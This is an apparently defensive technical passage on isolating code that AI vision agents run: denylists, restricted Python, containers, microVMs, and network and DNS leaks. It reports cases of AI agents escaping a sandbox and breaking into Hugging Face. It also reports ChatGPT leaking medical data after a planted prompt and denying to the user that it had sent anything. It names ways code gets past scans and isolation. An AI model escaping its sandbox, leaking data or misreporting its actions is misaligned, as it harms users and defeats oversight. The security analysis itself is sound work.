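CodeDance's sandbox treats each run as a transaction, so a run takes effect either completely or not at all. If a program crashes or exceeds the default limit of 15 seconds, the sandbox discards its partial changes and returns to the state after the last successful run. Suppose a program draws a red outline on the photograph and then crashes on a misspelled function name. Without the rollback, the model would receive only an error message, and its corrected program would start with the outline already in the picture.

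Song and colleagues do not explain how the sandbox restores the earlier state, or whether it also restores files that the program overwrote. If the sandbox saved only which object each variable refers to, the photograph's variable would still refer to the marked picture after the rollback. To undo the drawing, the sandbox needs a copy of the pixels from before the run.

Even a complete rollback undoes changes only when a program fails. If a program draws the outline and finishes normally, its changes stay. About 99% of the programs from the final CodeDance model run without an error, so most unwanted changes to a picture would probably come from programs that don't trigger the rollback.

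### Which systems document read-only access

The published descriptions differ in what they give the code and in how they protect it:

| System | What the code receives | Protection described |
|---|---|---|
| CodeDance, by Song and colleagues | A file in a private temporary directory | Separation between runs; rollback after a failed run |
| PyVision, by Zhao and colleagues | A Pillow object | A separate process; data exchange through variables |
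| DeepEyesV2, by Hong and colleagues | A Pillow object | An instruction not to write files |
| AXPO, by Kang and colleagues | Pillow objects and file paths | An instruction not to write files |
| RVLM, by Mayumu and colleagues | Base64 strings or web addresses | None specific to the stored images |
| *MuninAI* | General research code, not specifically images | A read-only filesystem with one scratch directory |

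Only MuninAI documents true read-only access, and it is not a vision agent. The five vision agents in the table give the code a copy, a variable or a string. Some may use a read-only mount that their papers don't mention, since the papers are mainly about training and accuracy. A developer who reuses a published design should assume there is no read-only mount and add one.

The gap is easier to excuse in research than in a product. A researcher who loses a benchmark image can download it again, but a customer's upload may be the only copy the host has.

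### Code that can read an image can copy it

Read-only access prevents code from changing the original image, but it does not keep the image confidential. Code that can read the photograph can save a duplicate in the scratch directory, print its pixel values as text or include it in the output. No mount setting can prevent this, because a vision agent has to copy pixels to do its job, as it does when it crops the price tag.

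Legitimate use of an image can come close to disclosing it. In RVLM, the code can send any of the patient's scans to a second model for a description. The original scans remain unchanged, but whichever service runs that model receives a copy. Whether a copy can reach anyone else depends on the sandbox's network access and on what the host does with the output.

The host should limit what the code can read by mounting a folder that contains only the images for the current task. If it mounts the upload folder for all customers instead, a read-only setting will prevent the code from changing the photographs but still let it read all of them.

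The file may also contain more than the picture. Photographs from phones often include the date, camera model and location. A host that makes a private copy can leave this information out, while a mount of the original exposes all of it. If the host removes the orientation tag, which tells software to turn a photograph that the camera stored sideways, it should first turn the pixels. Otherwise the code may work on a sideways picture while the model has an upright one, and the model's crop boxes will not fit.

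For some tasks, the code doesn't need the pixels. In *ToolSmith* (2026), an agent framework for questions that combine images with web search, the code-execution tool works mainly on the results of earlier tools, such as the coordinates of detected objects or the text read by a recognition tool. Other tools handle the pictures, which the model refers to by identifier. A program that adds up the prices on a shelf could therefore run without access to the shop photograph. But the results can be confidential too, since the recognized text of a scanned letter is usually the part the user wants to keep private.

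## Checking the code before it runs

A read-only mount protects the stored photograph while a program runs, and the host can also inspect the program beforehand and refuse to run it. The simplest check is a denylist, which blocks listed operations and permits all others. An allowlist is stricter because it permits only the operations it lists. Both checks are fast because the host parses the code anyway and can search a short program in milliseconds.

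### Denylists in three vision agents

Before running each program, the sandbox in Thyme (Zhang et al.) scans it for a list of dangerous operations, such as remove, unlink (another name for deleting a file), move and rename. If it finds one, it skips the whole program and returns an error to the model. CodeV (Hou et al.) scans for the same kinds of operation and also confines all file reading and writing to a controlled workspace.

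These scans can prevent a common accident. Suppose a program saves a temporary crop, enlarges it, and then deletes every JPEG in the folder to clean up. If the input photograph is in the same folder, the program deletes that too. The scan stops the program before any line runs, and the model can rewrite it without the clean-up. A scan would also refuse a program that deletes only its own temporary crop. The model then needs another turn to rewrite the program, but it can safely leave out the deletion because the host deletes the scratch directory anyway.

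Song and colleagues' list for CodeDance disables a few functions that could make the sandbox unstable, such as those that ask the user for input or end the Python process. A program that asks for input would wait until the time limit because no user is there to respond, and one that ends the process could erase the session's variables. Neither function changes an image file, and CodeDance uses private copies to protect the originals.

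### Matching names instead of effects

A scan can search the program's text for forbidden words, or search its syntax tree for calls to particular functions. Neither method is reliable, as a few ordinary lines show:

| Line of code | What it does | Text search for "remove" | Syntax-tree search for file deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `os.remove("/input/shop.jpg")` | Deletes the photograph | Refuses | Refuses |
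| `boxes.remove(duplicate)` | Drops an item from a list in memory | Refuses | Allows |
| `# remove the glare` | Nothing, because it is a comment | Refuses | Allows |
| `tag.save("/input/shop.jpg")` | Replaces the photograph with a crop | Allows | Allows |

The second and third lines are harmless, but a text search rejects them because a word matches. Image-analysis code often contains such words. The library scikit-image has a function called "remove_small_objects" that clears specks from a picture before a program counts what is left, and the table library pandas uses "rename" to change column headings. A syntax-tree search makes fewer of these mistakes because it can check whether "remove" belongs to Python's file module or to a list. To do this, it has to track what each program imports and under which name.

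The last line overwrites the input image, which a read-only rule should prevent, yet it contains no forbidden word. Adding "save" to the denylist would block it, but would also stop the price-tag program from saving its crop, because the two calls differ only in their path.

A host could scan the program before running it and refuse any save to the input folder. This works when the path appears in the program as a plain string. But programs often build a path as they run, for instance by adding "_crop" to the name of the input file, and a scan can't always determine the result. A read-only mount avoids this problem because the kernel checks the actual path when the program tries to write.

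Hou and colleagues state that the code CodeV writes has read-only access to the image. The protections they describe are the scan, the workspace and a time limit. If the image is in a writable part of that workspace, none of these would stop the code from overwriting it with an ordinary save.

A host can also replace a dangerous function with one that checks its arguments and raises an error if they are unsafe. Because the check happens during the run, it can use the finished path and distinguish a list from a file. However, image and plotting libraries may call the same function to clean up their own temporary files, so the replacement can break those libraries. The replacement also runs in the same Python process as the model's code, which may be able to undo it.

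### Restricted Python

Some systems do more than forbid a few file operations. They give the model a smaller version of Python that limits which modules a program may import and which built-in functions (those available without an import) it may call. The two examples here come from systems that do not work with images.

*ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that write and test solutions to programming exercises. The sandbox removes the built-in functions that run text as code and blocks opening files for writing. It also blocks importing five modules, which give access to the operating system, other programs, the network, bulk file operations and code written in C. Because the import rule is a denylist, a program can still import any module that the researchers did not think to block.

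The rules are tighter in the drug-information system that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, present. For each part of a question, a model writes a short program that calls a "skill", a Python object that queries one drug database. The sandbox applies three rules to the program:

- The syntax tree may not contain any of nine kinds of node (the elements that make up the tree). They cover "while" loops, "with" blocks, class definitions, short unnamed functions called lambdas, two ways of changing variables outside a function, and three forms of asynchronous code.
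- The program may import only four modules, which handle the JSON data format, mathematics, text patterns and statistics.
- It may use only 24 built-in names, among them "len", "sum", "sorted" and "print". The functions for opening files and for running text as code are not on the list.

The rules for imports and built-in names are allowlists, while the rule for syntax is a denylist. When Python gains new syntax, the denylist allows the new kind of node until someone adds it to the list. With an allowlist, someone would have to approve the node first.

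Wang and colleagues ban "while" to exclude loops that might never end. But a "for" loop over a trillion numbers passes the syntax rule and would run for hours, so the sandbox still needs its time limit.

DrugClaw's rules would reject the price-tag program at its first line, which imports Pillow. If a host added Pillow to the permitted modules, the program would pass, because it opens the photograph with Pillow's own function instead of Python's built-in one. It would still pass if it overwrote the photograph with the crop. A strict allowlist of syntax would not help, because both versions consist of the same kinds of node (an import, assignments, function calls and constants).

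The syntax rule would also reject some ordinary image code. Programs often use a "with" block to open a file so that Python closes it afterwards, and a lambda to sort detected objects from left to right. A host could permit both, but it would have to decide on every feature that image programs commonly use. A system like VisProg, with its 20 fixed modules, is an extreme case of this approach.

### What refusal rates measure

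Wang and colleagues report that their checks rejected fewer than 1% of the generated programs and that fewer than 0.5% of skill calls reached the time limit. These figures show that a model can work within tight rules when its task is narrow. Most of DrugClaw's programs only query a database and arrange the results, and four modules are usually enough for that. A vision agent writes more varied programs and would probably break such rules more often.

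Rejecting a program also does little harm in DrugClaw, because the system then sends the original query straight to the database skill. It records the failure without showing it to the user. A vision agent could similarly fall back on a fixed zoom tool if its code for a simple crop were rejected, but it would have no ready substitute for a program that measures the liquid in a container.

ExecuGraph's figures are less encouraging. Deekshith and colleagues sorted the failed runs on 30 exercises by cause. "Sandbox violation" accounted for 12.8% of failures when one model had a single attempt, 40% when it could retry after an error, and 41% with the full group of agents. The exercises are textbook problems, such as ordering courses by their prerequisites, and don't require access to files, the network or other programs. The sandbox therefore probably refused harmless code in many of these cases,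 perhaps because of an unnecessary import.

With retries, there were no more syntax errors or crashes, which had caused almost two thirds of the failures with a single attempt. The remaining failures were all wrong answers or sandbox violations. The violations made up 10% of runs in two of the three groups of exercises and none in the third. Models may find it easier to fix an ordinary error than to work around a refusal, but the violations may represent as few as two refused programs out of 30.

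These rates count the programs that the sandbox stopped but not the harmful ones that it let through, so none of them measures security. A host can estimate false refusals by running its scan over programs that people have judged harmless. To learn what the scan misses, the host must also run it over harmful ones, such as a program that overwrites its input.

### Why Python objects undermine the restrictions

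A function removed from the list of built-in names stays in the process's memory because Python itself and the loaded libraries still use it, so code may be able to reach it by another route.

Such routes exist because Python objects are linked to one another. Every value links to its class, and every class links to its parent classes. A function written in Python also links to the variables of the module that defined it. Programmers use these links to debug and to write flexible libraries, but hostile code can follow them from a permitted object to one meant to be hidden. If the host runs the code in its own process, the hidden objects may include the host's access key.

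Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could try to reach the host process through the skill object, so they place a proxy in front of that object. The proxy passes on ordinary requests but refuses access to the special names through which Python exposes its internal links. A secure sandbox needs equivalent protection for every object that the code can reach, including plain strings, errors and imported modules. One unprotected route can be enough for an attacker to escape, and a new version of Python or of a library can add another.

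Python's developers ran into the same problem with rexec, a former standard library module for restricted execution. A redesign of Python's classes created new ways to escape from it. According to the release notes for Python 2.3, published in 2003, nobody had the time or interest to repair the module, so the developers disabled it and told its users to rewrite their programs.

### What image libraries add

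DrugClaw's four modules are small compared with the libraries a vision agent needs. NumPy, Pillow and OpenCV all have their own functions for reading and writing files, so removing Python's built-in `open` function does not remove file access. NumPy can also load Python objects saved in the pickle format, and loading them can run code. This is off by default, but a program can turn it on.

A rule about which modules the model's code may import does not apply to imports inside a library. For example, Pillow's "show" function displays a picture by saving a temporary copy and starting an external viewer. The model's code can do both with one call to "show", without importing the modules for handling files or starting programs, because Pillow imports them itself.

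All three libraries do much of their work in compiled C or C++ code, which has direct access to the process's memory and isn't bound by Python's rules about names and syntax. If a flaw in that code lets an attacker take control of the process, checking the model's Python program offers no protection, because the program may do nothing more than open an image.

A host can reduce this exposure by withholding the libraries and offering a few functions of its own, such as one to crop an image and one to return a result. These functions would call Pillow internally, so the host would still have to trust Pillow's code and guard the links between objects. Each function also has to check its arguments, and the model can no longer use the rest of Pillow.

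### When a check is worth having

Unlike protection by the operating system, a check before the run can reject a program before any of it takes effect. When a program tries to overwrite a photograph on a read-only mount, the kernel blocks the write, but the earlier lines have already run. Those lines may have drawn on the preloaded image or changed a variable that the next program will use.

Checks are also useful in training. Zhang and colleagues ran the programs from their proposed training examples in the sandbox and discarded those that did not execute. If the scan was active at that stage, it also removed examples that delete or rename files, so the model had fewer chances to learn to do so. Hou and colleagues then drew 333,000 examples from this dataset to train CodeV.

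In CodeDance, Song and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the reward for each turn in which the code fails. The penalty also applies to earlier turns, shrinking to a fifth of its size with each step back, so a failure in the second turn also takes 0.1 from the first turn's reward. With this penalty, 99% of the trained model's programs ran successfully, compared with 91% without it. A model trained this way could also learn to avoid forbidden operations if each refusal to run its code counted as a failure.

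If a text search rejects a correct program during training because a comment contains "remove", the model loses reward for good code. It may learn to avoid the word, which has no value outside that sandbox. It may also learn to produce the forbidden effect in a way the scan does not detect, since the reward depends only on whether the code runs. A training system should therefore record refusals separately from crashes, and someone should inspect a sample of the refusals before they affect the reward.

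These benefits hold only when the code is merely mistaken. Attackers and models that go beyond their task can work around a denylist, and the model can learn from each refusal which operation to avoid. Deekshith and colleagues, whose sandbox also runs the code in a separate process, consider it sufficient for their experiments but say that adversarial settings would require stronger isolation. Hou and colleagues make the bolder claim that CodeV's code cannot affect outside files or processes. A scan for file operations can't support that claim, so it depends on how well the sandbox isolates the process.

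With reliable isolation, the host can keep its denylist short and use it mainly to give the model better error messages. A bare refusal of "remove" doesn't explain what went wrong. A more useful message would explain that the program tried to delete a file and that the host deletes temporary files itself, then tell the model to resubmit the program without that line.

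## Isolating the running process

A program that passes the host's checks runs with whatever access the operating system gives it. That access depends on where the host runs the code, for example in an ordinary process, in a container or on a separate kernel.

### What a subprocess contains

Zhao and colleagues run PyVision's code in a subprocess, a separate process that the main program starts. They say this keeps crashes and side effects in one run from affecting the rest of the session. It does contain crashes, because each process has its own memory. If a damaged image crashes OpenCV's compiled code, Linux ends the subprocess while the main program keeps running with the conversation intact. The same crash would end the main program if it ran the code inside its own process.

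A subprocess does much less to contain side effects. It normally runs under the same user account as the program that started it, with the same access to files and the network. By default it also inherits a copy of the main program's environment variables, which are named settings where many hosts keep access keys. Running the price-tag program in a subprocess would not stop it from overwriting the stored photograph or uploading it to a website. The measures Zhao and colleagues describe for their platform, which they call secure, only separate the memory and pass data through variables.

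A host can limit what a subprocess inherits. Deekshith and colleagues start the subprocess without the parent's environment variables, so the code cannot read the model service's access token from them. It could still read a token stored in a file.

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), which trains agents to work through a command line, restricts the process that runs an agent's command without Docker or administrator rights. A launcher starts the process in new user and network namespaces, which are private views of the system's accounts and network. Before running the command, the process gives up the ability to gain privileges and restricts its own file access through Landlock, a Linux security feature. The command can then read a fixed set of system folders and write only in its working directory. Because Landlock's rules are set before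 the command runs, the command cannot lift them, and every process it starts inherits them.

A watchdog outside the restricted process ends the run when its time is up. The description mentions no separate process namespace, so a process that detaches itself from the run might keep running. A container avoids this problem because the kernel ends every process in it when its main process ends.

### One run in a container

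For the price-tag program, the host could start a container with this command:

```
docker run -i --rm --name job41 \
  --user 10001:10001 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --ipc none --network none \
  --memory 1g --memory-swap 1g \
  --pids-limit 128 --cpus 1 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/41/input,dst=/input,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/41/scratch,dst=/scratch \
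  --workdir /scratch vision-python:1 python -
```

The run then goes through eight steps:

1. Start as an unprivileged user. The "user" option replaces root with an account that has no special rights. The next two options remove administrator privileges and block the code from regaining them through programs that run with their owner's rights.
2. Restrict the visible files and processes. The code sees only its own processes, the files in the container image "vision-python:1" and the two mounted folders. The "read-only" option blocks changes to Python and its libraries, and "ipc none" removes a small shared-memory area that Docker would otherwise leave writable. The container also has no outside network.
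3. Attach the read-only photograph and the scratch directory, with the same two mounts as before. The code starts in the scratch directory, and the host must give account 10001 permission to write there.
4. Filter system calls, which are the requests a process makes to the kernel, for instance to open a file. Docker applies a default filter without being asked. It blocks a few dozen calls that ordinary programs rarely need, such as the one that loads new code into the kernel.
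5. Cap resources. The code gets 1 GB of memory with no overflow onto disk, 128 processes and the equivalent of one processor core.
6. Run the program, which the host sends through standard input. If the program asks the user for input, it gets an error immediately because the host has closed that channel.
7. Stop the run. Docker's "run" command has no time limit, so the host has to keep time itself and kill "job41" after, say, 15 seconds. Killing only the command that started the container is not enough, because a background service keeps the container running.
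8. Discard the container. The "rm" option deletes it, and the host collects tag.png and deletes the scratch directory.

Luo and colleagues use a similar arrangement, with a fresh container for each task, an unprivileged user and fixed resource limits.

The command does not limit disk use. The scratch directory is an ordinary folder on the host, so a program that saves enlarged pictures in a loop could fill the disk within seconds. Setting a quota or putting the folder on a small separate volume can prevent this.

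The process limit can also stop harmless code. Linux counts threads towards it, and numerical libraries often start one thread for each processor core they detect. On a server with 96 cores, two such libraries could together exceed the limit of 128. *MuninAI* avoids this by fixing the number of threads as well as the share of processor time.

A system-call filter offers less protection for Python than for simpler programs. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a system for generating and running tests of model-written code, allows 78 calls for C and C++ but 312 for Python, because the interpreter needs more. Linux has fewer than 400 calls on ordinary 64-bit processors, so the Python allowlist permits most of them. A host could write a shorter list for image code, but it would have to test the list against every library and repeat the tests after updates.

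### Limits on time and memory

Published limits may apply to one program, a whole task or the life of a container. OpenAI gives a Code Interpreter container 1 GB of memory unless the developer chooses 4, 16 or 64 GB, and the container expires after 20 minutes without use. Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* lists a 30-second limit on code execution, but its example uses the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the limit for current models may differ.

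| System | Documented limit | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Thyme, by Zhang and colleagues | 10 seconds | Each run |
| AXPO, by Kang and colleagues | 12 seconds by default | Each call |
| CodeDance, by Song and colleagues | 15 seconds by default | Each call |
| VLM-in-Sandbox, by Yang and colleagues | 120 seconds | Each command |
| Luo and colleagues' coding agents | 30 minutes | The whole task |
| Gemini code execution, by Google Cloud | 30 seconds | Each run |
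| Code Interpreter, by OpenAI | 1 GB of memory by default | The container's life |
| Code Interpreter, by OpenAI | 20 minutes without use | The container |

Cropping the price tag takes a fraction of a second, well within even the shortest time limit. Loading libraries can take much longer, and that time counts towards the limit if the timer starts before they load. Zhang and colleagues chose a 10-second limit empirically but don't say how many correct programs it stopped.

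A time limit on each command still allows a task to run for a long time. Yang and colleagues permit up to 20 steps, so their commands could run for 40 minutes in total. In AXPO, the time limit is an argument of the Python tool, so the model can raise it above the default of 12 seconds unless the host enforces a maximum.

A memory limit of 1 GB would stop the program that enlarges the shop photograph to 3.6 GB of pixels. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a sandbox for testing programs during language model training that ends a process only when it uses more than 50 GB. That limit may protect a large training server, but a host with many customers needs a much lower one.

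A session can also run out of memory gradually. Each decoded copy of the photograph takes 36 MB, so 1 GB holds fewer than 28 copies even before counting Python and its libraries. OpenAI's memory setting is fixed for the life of the container, so a developer who needs more memory has to start a new one.

When the kernel ends a process for using too much memory, Python cannot write an error report. The host should report to the model which limit the program exceeded, or the model may try to fix correct code. It should also report sandbox failures separately from program failures. The Skywork team found that its first design for running tests in parallel could crash the sandbox and produce wrong test results.

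### A shared base with private changes

MuninAI's read-only filesystem contains a fixed set of scientific packages, and the code cannot install others. The restrictions apply from the first import, because importing a module runs code. A program cannot alter Pillow for the next run, but it fails if it needs a missing library. Google also provides a fixed set of libraries for Gemini's code execution, and users cannot add their own.

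*READIE* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible design. All sandboxes share one read-only set of system files, but each has a private layer for changes. When a program modifies a shared file, the system stores the new version in that sandbox's layer, and the original stays unchanged for the others. This method, known as copy-on-write, lets a program save files in unexpected places without affecting other sandboxes.

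Readie keeps the private layer in the sandbox's memory, so large files use up the 8 GB that each sandbox had in the tests. The sandbox cannot access the host's files, so the host would have to send the shop photograph as a variable.

Readie's main purpose is to start sandboxes quickly. On a large shared container image, importing one of three big libraries from disk took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds. More than half of that time went into compiling Python source into bytecode, the form that the interpreter runs. With bytecode compiled in advance, the imports took 1.00 to 2.80 seconds. Python can't save bytecode for the next run in a read-only container, so the host should compile it when building the image.

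Readie avoids most of the remaining work by saving snapshots of a sandbox's memory after the libraries have loaded. For a new program, it picks the snapshot with the lowest estimated start-up time:

start-up time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × snapshot size in MB + time to import missing packages

In one example, a snapshot with Pillow, OpenCV and the usual data libraries restores in about 0.46 seconds, which implies a size of about 45 MB. A snapshot with more packages covers more programs but takes longer to restore, so Readie keeps several small ones. If a package changes other modules when it loads, a snapshot that contains it can affect how programs behave even if they never import it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving such packages out.

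Across 1,535 test programs, Readie took an average of 0.77 seconds to start a sandbox and load the libraries, compared with about 4.9 seconds for a large shared image and about 17 seconds for installing packages on demand. On 832 programs from a separately generated set, Readie's average rose to 1.86 seconds. The slowest 5% of programs in that set took more than 7 seconds, compared with more than 1.57 seconds in the first set.

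Most of these programs analyse data rather than images, so the averages may not hold for a vision agent. The gain also depends on how long the code runs. Readie cut the total running time by a factor of 13 on a benchmark of short questions about data files, but by a factor of only 1.2 on two benchmarks with longer programs. Cropping code is short, so it should run much faster if every program gets a new sandbox. If the agent keeps one sandbox for a whole session, most of the start-up delay occurs only once, although agents imported new packages after their first turn in 30.8% of the sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied.

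### What each design shares with the host

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where their security boundary lies. Containers and restricted processes share the host's kernel, while a microVM, a small virtual machine started for one job, has its own. WebAssembly, a compact instruction format, relies on a runtime that confines a program to a fixed area of memory and lets it call only selected functions.

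gVisor, which Readie uses, lies between a container and a microVM. It is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles the code's system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host's kernel.

| Design | Still shared with the host | Start-up cost | Image libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprocess (PyVision) | Kernel, user account, files and network | Usually tens of milliseconds, plus imports | Work normally |
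| Container (VLM-in-Sandbox) | Kernel and any mounted folders | Usually under a second, plus imports | Work normally |
| User-space kernel (gVisor in Readie) | Host kernel, through fewer calls | 0.32 s plus 3.1 ms per MB, with libraries in the snapshot | Work; one snapshot holds Pillow and OpenCV |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | About 125 ms by its developers' figure, plus imports | Work normally |
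| WebAssembly (Pyodide, a version of Python) | The runtime's process and the functions it offers | Often seconds for Python with image libraries | Need special builds, which exist for NumPy, Pillow and OpenCV |

The start-up figures come from different machines and cover different steps, so they don't give a reliable ranking. Still, start-up speed seems a weak reason to choose a container over a microVM for image code, since importing one large library can take longer than starting either.

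Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, because code that takes over a microVM's kernel still has to escape the program that runs the virtual machine. He notes that Amazon's cloud service Lambda and E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, both run untrusted code in Firecracker microVMs. He bases his ranking of containers and microVMs on their architecture, as his tests compare how usable different sandboxes are, not how well they withstand attacks. He adds that security also depends on how well developers implement a design.

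Changing the isolation does not require retraining the model. Yang and colleagues say that another sandbox can replace Docker in their system if it offers the same files and tools. An operator who already uses Docker can also install gVisor and select it by adding one option to the command above. The operator should still test the image libraries, because gVisor does not support every system call and can slow down programs that make many of them.

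### Flaws in container runtimes and kernels

A container depends on its runtime, the program that sets up its restrictions and starts its main process, as well as on the kernel that enforces them. Docker's default runtime is runc. These flaws from 2022 to 2025 show how each layer can fail:

| Flaw | Class | Effect | Fix | Designs exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc, 2024 (CVE-2024-21626) | Leaked reference to a host folder | Access to host files, escape from the container | runc 1.1.12 | Containers that use runc |
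| runc, 2025 (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881) | Unsafe handling of mounts and links | Writes to protected system files, possible escape | runc 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 | Containers that use runc |
| Linux, 2022 (Dirty Pipe, CVE-2022-0847) | Uninitialized memory in the code for pipes | Changes to files that a process may only read | Linux 5.10.102, 5.15.25 and 5.16.11 | Subprocesses and containers |
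| Linux, 2024 (CVE-2024-1086) | Use of memory after its release, in network filtering | An ordinary user gains root access | Kernel updates from early 2024 | Processes that can create user namespaces |
| Wasmtime, 2023 (CVE-2023-26489) | Wrong address calculation by the compiler | Access to memory outside the program's area | Wasmtime 4.0.1, 5.0.1 and 6.0.1 | WebAssembly programs run by Wasmtime on x86-64 processors |

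Dirty Pipe matters especially for read-only input images because it worked even through read-only mounts. It changed the copy of a file that the kernel keeps in memory, so every process on the machine could see the altered photograph even though the version on disk might stay intact. The same flaw could alter a library in a base image that several containers share. A private copy of the photograph limits the damage from changes to the photograph, but it doesn't protect the shared library.

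The 2025 runc flaws mainly affect hosts that let untrusted users choose the container image or its mounts. In the price-tag example, the host chooses both, and the model's code starts only after the runtime has set up the container. The 2024 runc flaw is a greater concern for sessions, because it could also affect a host that starts new programs in an existing container.

The 2024 kernel flaw shows a risk of isolating a process without administrator rights. The design in *Learning CLI Agents* needs Linux to let ordinary users create user namespaces, which also gives them access to the faulty network code. Docker's default filter normally prevents a container from creating these namespaces.

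Code in gVisor or a microVM does not directly reach the faulty parts of the host's kernel, so these flaws alone would not normally let it escape. Such designs can have their own flaws, as Wasmtime did. Models may also look for flaws without a human attacker's help. Prasakis cites the case in which OpenAI's agents exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to leave their sandbox, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

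A host therefore has to install fixes promptly. An update to runc protects containers that the host starts afterwards, while a kernel update usually takes effect only after a restart. A host that runs microVMs has to update both its own kernel and the guest kernel in its microVM images.

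## Network access, credentials and state left behind

A sandbox enforces only the limits set in its configuration, so even a fully patched host can leak a customer's photograph. Code can cause harm without escaping the sandbox if the configuration allows outside connections, exposes an access key or lets a process keep running.

### Cropping needs no connection

The price-tag program doesn't need network access because it reads one file, writes another and uses a library already in the container image. The same is true of programs that count pixels or measure a distance. The Docker command in the previous section therefore sets the network to "none", so the container can connect only to itself.

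The system prompt of *S1-VL* tells the model that internet access is disabled and outside requests will fail. This should save turns the model might otherwise use on attempted downloads. The sandbox still has to block connections, because a prompt cannot enforce the restriction.

Luo and colleagues tested off-the-shelf command-line agents, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, which run inside the container and need network access to call their models. The agents can also use the network to install packages, although the container already has the standard imaging libraries. The pictures come from a benchmark, so a leak would do little harm. If a company used the same setup for customers' medical scans without restricting which sites the container can reach, any program the model wrote could upload a scan to any website.

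If a vision agent's loop runs on the host, the sandbox doesn't need network access to contact the model. If the host also installs the libraries in advance, the code doesn't need to download anything.

Network access is a separate choice from the type of isolation. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 study by Park for the security company Trend Micro, compared two ChatGPT features that run Python. Data Analyst, formerly called Code Interpreter, used containers and blocked internet access. Canvas ran the code in the user's browser through WebAssembly and allowed internet access.

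### No network, an allowlist or preinstalled packages

| Policy | What it allows | What can still leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Work on files inside the sandbox | Nothing over the network | Downloads and web requests fail |
| Destination allowlist | Connections to listed services | Anything that a listed service accepts | Someone has to maintain the list |
| Preinstalled packages | Imports without a download | Depends on the network setting | Programs that need another library fail |

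Most image work is best done with preinstalled packages and no network access. The host still has to trust the packages. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, counted more than 270 third-party packages in a code interpreter from Amazon Web Services. If an attacker compromised one of them, the malicious code would run as soon as a program imported the package. Without a network, that code could still damage files in the sandbox, but it would have no direct way to send them out.

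An allowlist controls where a program connects, but usually not what it sends. If a host permits a cloud storage service so that programs can fetch photographs, a hostile program may be able to copy a photograph into an attacker's account on the same service, since anyone can rent space there. The host can route requests through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the code and can refuse uploads. A simpler option is to fetch the photograph before the task starts and leave the network off.

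### Leaks through name lookups

To reach a website, a program first looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). The lookup can pass through several servers to one that the owner of the site's name controls. It can therefore carry information out of a sandbox, and the reply can carry information back, even if the sandbox blocks the connection that would normally follow. In 2026, security researchers disclosed that two large hosted services had left this path open.

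Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how, after a single malicious prompt in an otherwise ordinary conversation, ChatGPT's code environment could send out the user's messages, text from uploaded files or the model's own conclusions. The prompt could come from a website offering productivity tips or from the hidden instructions of a custom version of ChatGPT.

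In the demonstration, a user gave a custom "personal doctor" a PDF of laboratory results, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before an integration sends data to an outside service, but no such request appeared. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. A host therefore has to monitor the sandbox's traffic itself, because it can't rely on the model to report a leak.

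The same path let the researchers run commands in the container and receive the results outside the conversation, where ChatGPT's usual safety checks did not apply. OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt*, it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

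Sending a 36-megabyte array of pixels through lookups is slow, but an attacker rarely needs the whole image. The vision agent can read the name on a scan or the account number on a photographed bill and send only those few characters.

The other service was the Code Interpreter in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for building agents. It offers a public mode with full internet access, a "Sandbox" mode, and a mode that connects it to a private network the customer controls. AWS originally described Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but BeyondTrust found that code could still look up public domain names. AWS runs the interpreter in Firecracker microVMs, so each session had its own kernel, but this didn't prevent the lookups because the configuration allowed the route they took.

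AWS had kept lookups available so that code could reach its storage service, S3. BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, withdrew it within weeks, and decided in December to correct the documentation instead. It closed the path in mid-April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. During those months, AWS recommended the private-network mode, in which customers can filter lookups but must set up the filter themselves. Customers who had chosen Sandbox mode to avoid that work had weaker protection than they expected.

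### A package server that accounts shared

A package server inside the provider's own network lets programs install libraries without contacting outside websites, which seems safer than open internet access, but it can also let data pass between accounts. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's containers access to such a server. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* reports that Check Point found the credentials in each container let programs change some of the metadata on the server's files as well as download packages, and containers belonging to other accounts could read the changes.

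The containers could not contact one another directly, but an attacker's container could leave an instruction on the server for a victim's session to collect, and the session could return data the same way. In Check Point's demonstration, the data included emails from a Gmail account that the victim had connected to ChatGPT. The attack worked only if the victim's session had first received a malicious prompt, and it could reach only services that the victim had already connected.

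According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, the path was already closed when Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the server. An allowlist would not have exposed the problem, because the server was a legitimate destination. A host that needs a package server should give containers download-only credentials and test that restriction by trying to write from one account and read from another.

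Data can also leave through other parts of a product, even when the code sandbox's network is turned off. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw, since patched, in ChatGPT's preview of web pages that let crafted content get around Lockdown Mode, a setting with tighter restrictions, and send out chat data.

In 2026, AI laboratories reported that their agents had reached external systems from test or training environments. CircleID covered one such case, which happened during training at OpenAI.

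### Credentials within the code's reach

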